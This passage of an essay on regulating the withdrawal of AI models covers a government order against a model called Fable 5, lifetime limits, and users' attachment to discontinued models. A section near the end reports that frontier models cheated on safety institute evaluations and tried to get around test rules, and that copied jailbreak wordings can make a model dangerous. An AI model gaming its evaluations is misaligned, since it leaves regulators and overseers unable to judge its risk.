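Some people would withdraw an unsafe product immediately. In *From bans to recalls*, Bernstein (2026) discusses the harm that AI companions may do to children and argues that proposed bans on them are really recalls, which would keep unsafe products off the market until companies redesign them. She also points out that a common safety standard lets a company build a safer product without losing customers to a less careful competitor. Her argument is strong for children's companions but weaker for a model that many organisations rely on. A child who loses a companion is unlikely to suffer the kind of harm that a hospital's patients might if its software failed.

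Others want a proper assessment before any withdrawal. *Check Before Launch*, from the American think tank Third Way, objects that the order against Fable 5 did not follow a systematic evaluation or a finding that the model was riskier than others. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the research. Anthropic had given her the report and had an interest in her opinion. But Anthropic also tested weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and says every one could produce the same attack demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to prevent use of that method.

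Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. It warned that withdrawing models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop almost all new releases. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also saw a political danger, calling the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI". These are good arguments for assessing the flaw before deciding whether to withdraw a model. If the government then decides to withdraw it, it can still set a date so that customers know when the model will go.

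A government could instead give every version the same maximum life, perhaps two years. It would not need to prove that any version was unsafe, and the limit might remove some undiscovered flaws. But developers already retire most of their main versions within about two and a half years, so the gain would be small except for versions running on other companies' servers. The limit would also not help with a flaw found three days after release, and it could force customers to move from a well-tested version to a less familiar one.

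Users have an interest in keeping a model they know. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to save GPT-4o, describes earlier research on users of Soulmate, an AI companion that was shut down. Some saw the shutdown as a technical matter, and others compared it to a death. The study also cites an argument that discontinuing a model is a form of "dispossession" that existing law does not adequately address. Governments similarly worry about depending on a foreign company. After the order against Fable 5, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", as Just Security reported. These concerns support giving notice and letting people save their conversations, but they are a poor reason to keep a seriously dangerous version available to everyone.

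### Where the comparison with machinery fails

A model's danger is much harder to measure than a train's. Officials could count the people who fell from slam doors each year and estimate how many falls locks would prevent. AI regulators rely heavily on tests, and models can distort the results. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that finds a forbidden shortcut may appear to have a skill it lacks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one set of cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules. An estimate of how many attacks a version would make possible could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In the invented example, a difference that large was enough to change the businesses' deadline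 from four weeks to none.

A model that seemed safe can also become dangerous overnight, with no change to its weights, if one user finds a new way to word a request that everyone else with access can copy. The Mark 1 coaches, by contrast, had the same structural weakness in 1999 as in 1988, so the government could sensibly set a ban several years ahead. Announcing a model's retirement could also make things worse by helping attackers find the flaw, so the regulator would have to publish the date and the version but keep the details of the flaw secret until the shutdown.

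Withdrawing a model may also achieve little if another model can do the same harm. Withdrawing a Mark 1 coach made the people who would have ridden in it safer, whatever happened to the rest of the fleet. An attacker who loses one model can switch to another within minutes, so the regulator has to compare the withdrawn model with everything else still available, including open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.
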